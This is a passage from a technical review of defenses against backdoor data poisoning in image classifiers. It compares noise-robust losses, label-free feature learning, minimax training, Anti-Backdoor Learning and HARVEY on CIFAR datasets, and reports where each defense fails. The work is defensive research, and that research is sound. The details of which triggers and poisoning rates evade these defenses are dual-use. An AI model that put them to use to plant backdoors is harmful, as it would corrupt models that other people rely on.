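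The weights before the network fits the poison matter more. All examples start with about the same weight, so the loss does not hold back a trigger that the network learns quickly. But if the network first learns to recognize frogs, the probability $p_y$ that it assigns to the label "airplane" for a poisoned frog might drop to 0.001. The example's weight is then only 0.008, and the loss suppresses it just as it suppresses a random error. Generalized cross-entropy should therefore protect against backdoors that the network learns late.

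An experiment by Li, Xia and colleagues fits this prediction. They poisoned 100 training pictures, 0.2% of the total, with either a local or a global trigger. They compared cross-entropy and generalized cross-entropy with dynamics-aware loss (DAL), which they designed for label noise. DAL gradually raises $q$ to 1.5 during training and later adds a term that rewards confident predictions. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three runs.

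| Dataset | Trigger | Cross-entropy | Generalized cross-entropy | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | local | 99.9% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | global | 68.2% | 38.6% | 29.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | local | 96.1% | 98.8% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | global | 49.4% | 29.5% | 17.0% |

Generalized cross-entropy almost eliminated the local backdoor on CIFAR-10 and lowered ordinary accuracy by only about one percentage point. Li, Xia and colleagues explain that the poisoned examples are so rare that the network learns them late, after the patterns that most examples share. They didn't measure the loss on the poisoned examples during training, but their explanation is consistent with the evidence that the reversal depends on the number of poisoned examples.

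There are at least two possible reasons why generalized cross-entropy failed against the local trigger on CIFAR-100. One is that the network learned the backdoor earlier than on CIFAR-10. Both datasets had 100 poisoned pictures, but CIFAR-100 has only 500 pictures per class, compared with 5,000 on CIFAR-10. In Li and Liu's model of how features compete during training, this makes the trigger more likely to be learned first.

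Alternatively, the loss may have been too weak. In their label-noise experiments, Li, Xia and colleagues used $q = 0.9$ on CIFAR-10 and $q = 0.7$ on CIFAR-100. If they kept these values for the backdoor tests, a poisoned example with $p_y = 0.001$ would have had about four times as much weight on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10.

DAL's success on CIFAR-100 favors the second explanation. In the label-noise experiments on that dataset, DAL started at $q = 0.6$, so for roughly the first 17 of 150 epochs it suppressed hard examples less than generalized cross-entropy did. If it started there in the backdoor test too, a network that learned the backdoor early should have learned it under DAL. Later in training, DAL gives more weight to examples the network has already fitted, which would have preserved the backdoor. Since the attack almost never succeeded, the network probably hadn't learned the backdoor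 by the time DAL became stricter.

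## Changes that let noise-robust training work on poisoned data

Noise-robust training fails on many poisoned datasets because the network fits the poisoned examples too easily. A defender can prevent the trigger from making these examples easier to fit than ordinary mislabeled ones. Alternatively, the defender can leave the trigger's effect in place and treat an unusually low loss as a sign of poisoning.

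### Learning features without labels

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, remove the advantage by hiding the labels from most of the network. Their defense has three stages:

1. They train all but the last layers without labels, using a method called SimCLR. It makes two randomly altered copies of each picture (cropped, recolored or blurred) and trains the network to give both copies similar features, and different pictures different ones.
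2. They freeze these layers and train only the last ones, using all the pictures and their given labels.
3. They keep the labels of the half of the examples with the lowest loss and discard the other labels. Then they fine-tune the whole network with MixMatch, the semi-supervised method that DivideMix also uses, and repeat the selection after every epoch.

After ordinary training, the poisoned pictures formed their own cluster in the network's features, but after SimCLR they lay among the pictures of their true class. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of labels, which means nothing links the trigger to the target class, and to SimCLR's random alterations, which damage the trigger.

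Counting supporters shows how this changes the second stage. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, there are 250 poisoned frogs labeled "airplane" and 4,750 clean frogs. If the features ignore the trigger ($\tau = 0$), the push on a poisoned frog toward its label is $250 \times 0.9s - 4{,}750 \times 0.1s = -250s$, and the push on a clean frog is $4{,}250s$. Because the push on the poisoned frog is negative, the first step raises its loss, as it did for the mislabeled cats.

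The second stage also uses a loss designed for label noise. Ordinary cross-entropy is $-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$, where $q_k$ is 1 for the given label and 0 for every other class. Reverse cross-entropy swaps $p$ and $q$, with a constant $-C$ in place of $\log 0$. As *Two Sides of the Same Coin* points out, the sum then reduces to $C(1 - p_y)$, which is just mean absolute error multiplied by $C$. Symmetric cross-entropy combines the two:

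$$L_{\text{SCE}} = -a \log p_y + b\,C\,(1 - p_y).$$

Huang and colleagues set $a = 0.1$ and $b = 1$. The gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $a + bC p_y$. If $C$ is 9.2, this weight is 8.4 when the label's predicted probability is 0.9, but only 0.19 when it is 0.01. Like generalized cross-entropy, the loss gives little weight to labels that contradict what the network has learned. With these features, that includes the poisoned labels.

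The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned (2.5% for CL). The third column shows results for the same pipeline when it learns the features from the labels. The next two columns show results when the pipeline stops after the second stage.

| Attack | No defense | Features learned with labels | Without labels, cross-entropy | Without labels, symmetric cross-entropy | Full defense |
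|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| Blend | 98.3% | 99.9% | 12.2% | 6.2% | 1.7% |
| WaNet | 98.6% | 98.4% | 9.5% | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| CL | 99.2% | 98.5% | 5.9% | 5.4% | 0.3% |

Most of the protection comes from learning the features without labels. Even ordinary cross-entropy works fairly well on such features, while symmetric cross-entropy and filtering give no protection when the features are learned with labels. Replacing symmetric cross-entropy with generalized cross-entropy or another robust loss made little difference. The full defense lowered ordinary accuracy by two to three and a half percentage points.

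The filter worked because the poisoned examples had moved to the high end of the loss ranking. Of the 25,000 examples that kept their labels, only 6 to 38 were poisoned, depending on the attack. That is fewer than the 50 that Li and colleagues found sufficient for some attacks to succeed.

In every column, the trigger has the same label consistency and appears in the same number of pictures. These two factors therefore aren't enough to create a backdoor if the network's features barely respond to the trigger. This supports the easy-feature explanation but also suggests that ease isn't a fixed property of the trigger, since a network trained with labels can make the trigger easy by building a detector for it. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the missing labels, because SimCLR also alters the pictures more heavily than ordinary training does.

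CL's poisoned pictures have correct labels. Huang and colleagues explain the CL result by saying that the attack's adversarial noise makes these pictures resemble other classes to a network, so their correct labels look wrong. The SIG attack adds only stripes to correctly labeled pictures. If the features ignored the stripes, those pictures would look like clean examples and the filter would keep them. The main comparison doesn't test this case because it doesn't include SIG.

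A retest shows that this defense can fail. *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, which proposes a competing defense, tested this one with the published settings and 10% poisoning. On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, the attack success rate after the defense was 15% for BadNets and WaNet but almost 100% for Blend and CL. In the Blend run, 11.6% of the examples that kept their labels were poisoned, so the filter had raised the poisoning rate. With a smaller network, the attack success rate for Blend was only 8%.

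The higher poisoning rate doesn't obviously explain the failure, because Huang and colleagues report that their defense still worked at 20%. The features SimCLR learns may depend on training details that differ between the two implementations. The original results show that removing the trigger's advantage can work, but the retest casts doubt on whether SimCLR reliably removes it.

### Training against the worst small change

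Liu takes a different approach in the thesis whose tests of unmodified methods appeared earlier. It keeps the labels but trains the network to ignore small changes to the picture. The objective is

$$\min_f \; \max_{\|c\| \le r} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\bigl(f(x_i + c),\, y_i\bigr),$$

where $f$ is the network and $c$ is a change to the pixels of size at most $r$. The maximization finds the change that raises the loss most, and the minimization trains the network to do well despite it. This kind of objective is called minimax. All pictures in a batch get the same change, just as all poisoned pictures get the same trigger.

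Suppose the network starts to rely on a trigger no larger than $r$. Adding that trigger to clean frogs would raise their loss, so the maximization tends to move $c$ toward the trigger. The network then trains on frogs that have something like the trigger and the label "frog", which act as cover examples. If the network stops responding to the trigger, a poisoned frog labeled "airplane" is like any other mislabeled example, and a noise-robust method can deal with it.

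Liu supports this with a bound on $R_{\text{trig}}$, the expected loss on new pictures with the trigger, measured against their true classes:

$$R_{\text{trig}} \le R_c + \Lambda(2r + \epsilon r) + \Gamma.$$

Here $R_c$ is the average loss on the changed training pictures, $\Lambda$ is the most that the loss can change per unit change in the picture, $\epsilon$ is the share of poisoned examples, and $\Gamma$ accounts for the usual gap between training and new data. The trigger and the change $c$ can differ by at most $2r$, which gives the first part of the middle term. The second part comes from the share $\epsilon$ of training pictures that already carry the trigger. A network that responds less to small changes has a smaller $\Lambda$.

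However, $R_c$ uses the *correct* labels, which the defender doesn't have. Liu therefore uses a noise-robust method both to choose $c$ and to update the network. Self-paced learning (SPL), for example, uses only the examples with the lowest loss in each batch for both steps. The bound guarantees a good result only if the noise-robust method keeps $R_c$ low.

The table gives results for blended noise at a 25% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10. In both columns, a prediction is correct if it matches the true class.

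| Training method | Accuracy with trigger | Accuracy without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0% | 85.1% |
| Minimax alone | 57.0% | 58.9% |
| PRL | 6.8% | 71.5% |
| PRL with minimax | 77.0% | 77.8% |
| SPL | 11.6% | 67.9% |
| SPL with minimax | 52.4% | 65.1% |
| Bootstrap | 2.1% | 85.0% |
| Bootstrap with minimax | 33.3% | 80.9% |

With minimax training alone, the trigger had almost no effect on accuracy. But the network misclassified about 40% of all pictures, as you might expect if the poisoned examples had become ordinary label errors. Adding PRL, which filters examples by the size of their prediction error, raised accuracy to almost 78% both with and without the trigger. These results fit the idea that minimax training turns the backdoor problem into a label-noise problem, which PRL then solves.

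The checkerboard trigger was harder to defend against. At the same poisoning rate, minimax training raised accuracy on triggered pictures from 46% to 78% for PRL, but only from 11% to 22% for SPL and from 2.0% to 2.8% for Bootstrap. This is probably because the checkerboard changes a few pixels by a large amount, while the method assumes a small trigger. But trigger size can't be the whole explanation, because Bootstrap improved far more on CIFAR-100, from 3% to 44%, with the same trigger and poisoning rate.

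This experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the reversal. Minimax training makes the network less sensitive to the trigger, which supports the easy-feature explanation, but it also lowers label consistency by making similar patterns appear with correct labels. Liu measured accuracy at the end of training, so we don't know whether the poisoned losses fell later.

Liu argues that, like minimax training, SimCLR makes a network less sensitive to small changes, because SimCLR learns without labels to give similar features to slightly different versions of a picture. On this view, both methods weaken the network's response to the trigger.

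### Using low loss to find the poison

Anti-Backdoor Learning, the defense that Li and colleagues based on their loss curves, uses the trigger's advantage against it. For the first 20 epochs, it minimizes

$$L_1 = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{sign}(\ell_i - \gamma)\,\ell_i, \qquad \gamma = 0.5.$$

This is the threshold rule from the discussion of cover examples. When an example's loss falls below 0.5, the sign turns negative and training pushes the loss back up, but the losses of many poisoned examples still drop well below the threshold.

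The same rule applies to both groups, so the poisoned examples must escape the push, probably because it weakens as the loss approaches zero. The gradient's size, $1 - p_y$, is 0.39 at a loss of 0.5 but only 0.01 at a loss of 0.01. The push therefore has little effect on an example whose loss quickly drops well below the threshold.

After 20 epochs, the method isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. In the BadNets test on CIFAR-10, all 500 isolated examples were poisoned, compared with 26% after ordinary training. The network then trains normally on all the data for 60 epochs to recover its accuracy. For the last 20 epochs, it minimizes

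$$L_2 = \frac{1}{|D_r|} \sum_{i \in D_r} \ell_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_s|} \sum_{i \in D_s} \ell_i,$$

where $D_s$ contains the isolated suspects and $D_r$ the rest. The minus sign makes the network unlearn the labels of the suspects.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.73% to 7.69%, while ordinary accuracy rose slightly, from 83.6% to 84.8%. The highest remaining success rate was 29.8%, for a composite attack that uses ordinary image features as its trigger. The defense reduced the success rates of SIG, FC and LBA to below 0.1%, although the loss on their poisoned examples had fallen more slowly than for the other attacks in the original loss curves. Such a defense can work even if the poisoned loss doesn't reach zero within two epochs, as long as it can find enough poisoned examples among those with the lowest loss.

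Discarding the suspected examples, though simpler, isn't enough. When Li and colleagues removed the 500 isolated examples and retrained a network from scratch, the attack success rate stayed at 100%, because 4,500 poisoned pictures remained. Removing 20% of the data lowered the rate to 11.2%. They add that some poisoned examples may have a high loss even though the average is low, and that a network has already learned the backdoor by the time low losses reveal it. A defender who wants to keep the network therefore also has to make it unlearn the backdoor.

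Unlearning works with so few examples because the two averages in $L_2$ count equally. At a 10% poisoning rate, the 4,500 remaining poisoned pictures make up about 9% of $D_r$, while poisoned pictures make up all of $D_s$ if the isolation is perfect. The push against the trigger is then about 11 times the push toward it. The advantage shrinks at higher poisoning rates, and the defense gets weaker:

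| Poisoning rate | Calculated push against the trigger, relative to push toward it | BadNets | Trojan | Blend | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 3.0% | 3.8% | 16.2% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 5.0% | 16.1% | 27.3% | 25.7% |
| 70% | 1.4 | 5.0% | 29.3% | 62.3% | 69.4% |

The last four columns show the attack success rate after the defense.

Raising the loss on 500 poisoned examples removes the network's response to the trigger in pictures it wasn't trained on, which is good evidence that poisoned examples have gradients in common. Unlearning 500 random label errors should have little effect on the other errors, because each depends on details of its own picture. But the unlearning happens at the end of training, so it doesn't prove that shared gradients caused the early drop in loss.

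The results of this defense have held up better than those of Huang and colleagues. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* retested it against six attacks on CIFAR-10 and found an average attack success rate of 5.5% for a small network and 11.2% for an 18-layer one. Some attacks still succeeded often: WaNet reached 56% with the 18-layer network, and Blend reached almost 100% on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of photographs. Qi and colleagues also found failures at low poisoning rates. Together, these results suggest that a low average can hide attacks that the defense barely stops.

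### Concentrating the poison

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* develops the idea further in a defense called HARVEY, which trains a network to learn the backdoor but perform poorly on everything else, then uses that network to find the poisoned examples. The reasoning is that a backdoor is easier to learn than the ordinary task, so a network that recognizes poisoned examples should be easier to train than one that recognizes clean ones.

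HARVEY first trains a network for 20 epochs and selects the half of the data with the lowest loss. It then trains a new network on this half and makes it unlearn the other half. The new network's losses give a better set of suspected poisoned examples, and in the next round HARVEY trains on the half of these with the lowest loss. If each halving kept all the poison, a poisoning rate of 10% would rise to 20%, then 40%, then 80%. Small-loss selection is dangerous because it concentrates poison in this way, but HARVEY uses the selected examples only to find the poison.

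After about ten rounds, the network flags nearly all the poisoned pictures, but also most of the clean pictures in the target class. HARVEY therefore rechecks the flagged pictures with the network from the first round, which still recognizes ordinary objects to some extent. It returns a picture to the clean set if this network fits it poorly. Finally, it trains a new network on the clean set alone.

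With an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell to 0.85% and ordinary accuracy hardly changed. HARVEY removed 99.7% of the poisoned examples on average, leaving about 15 out of 5,000. About a third of the examples it discarded were clean, but at this poisoning rate they made up only around 6% of the clean data. These results come from HARVEY's developers, whose main experiments used poisoning rates of about 10%, where networks usually learn the poison early.

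The paper attributes part of this success to reverse cross-entropy, which HARVEY uses to separate the examples. But cross-entropy and reverse cross-entropy both depend only on $p_y$ and fall as it rises, so for a given network they rank the examples in the same order. HARVEY's threshold of $C/2$ is equivalent to $p_y = 0.5$, or a cross-entropy of 0.69.

In the comparison that favored reverse cross-entropy, the alternative appears to have used a cross-entropy threshold of 5.0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.007. The method would therefore treat an example as poisoned even if the network gave its label a probability of only 1%. It would discard many more clean pictures, which fits the reported loss of accuracy, so the comparison mostly tests two different cutoffs. Reverse cross-entropy can still be convenient because its fixed range suggests a natural threshold.

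### Random errors and poison in the same dataset

The tests described here added poison to datasets whose other labels were mostly correct. A dataset collected from outside sources could easily contain random label errors too. If the network learns the poison early, the poisoned examples will be mixed with easy clean examples at the low end of the loss ranking, and the randomly mislabeled examples will be mixed with hard clean examples at the high end.

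Suppose a dataset has 40,000 clean examples, 5,000 random errors and 5,000 poisoned examples. After a few epochs of ordinary training, the losses might look like this:

| Group | Loss below 0.1 | Loss from 0.1 to 3 | Loss above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4,000 | 34,000 | 2,000 |
| Randomly mislabeled | 0 | 500 | 4,500 |
| Poisoned | 4,500 | 400 | 100 |

Only 10% of the clean examples have a loss below 0.1, yet they make up almost half of that column. If the defender discards the examples with the lowest and highest losses, 34,900 examples remain, and 6,000 clean pictures are lost. About 1.4% of the remaining examples are randomly mislabeled, which should do little harm. But another 400 are poisoned, which is enough for many attacks, so the model may still learn a backdoor.

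High-loss mislabeled examples and low-loss backdoor examples need different treatment. Each random error does limited harm, so discarding or down-weighting most of them is enough. For the backdoor examples, the defender has to either find nearly all of them or use a sample of them for unlearning. Anti-Backdoor Learning needs only a small, pure sample, but its later training uses ordinary cross-entropy, which would let the network memorize the random errors. A loss designed for label noise could replace cross-entropy in that phase.

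HARVEY would probably keep the randomly mislabeled examples in its final training set, because its backdoored network gives their labels a low probability, as it does for most clean examples. In the dataset above, removing all the poison would leave 45,000 examples, 11% of them mislabeled. Co-teaching or another noise-robust method could then train on this set safely.

Learning features without labels would simplify the problem if it worked reliably. Poisoned examples with wrong labels would then have high loss, as randomly mislabeled examples do, and a single filter could remove both. Keeping the labels of only half the data, as Huang and colleagues do, would still leave up to 25,000 correctly labeled examples, and the network could learn from the other pictures without their labels.

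The defender usually doesn't know the poisoning rate, which affects whether to look for poisoned examples among the lowest or the highest losses. When Shen and Sanghavi poisoned 0.5% of CIFAR-10, the network learned the clean examples first. In such a dataset, the examples with the lowest losses are mainly easy clean pictures, so a method that unlearns them would miss the backdoor. Using such a method on a clean dataset may reduce accuracy only slightly, though. When Li and colleagues ran Anti-Backdoor Learning on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 88.4%.
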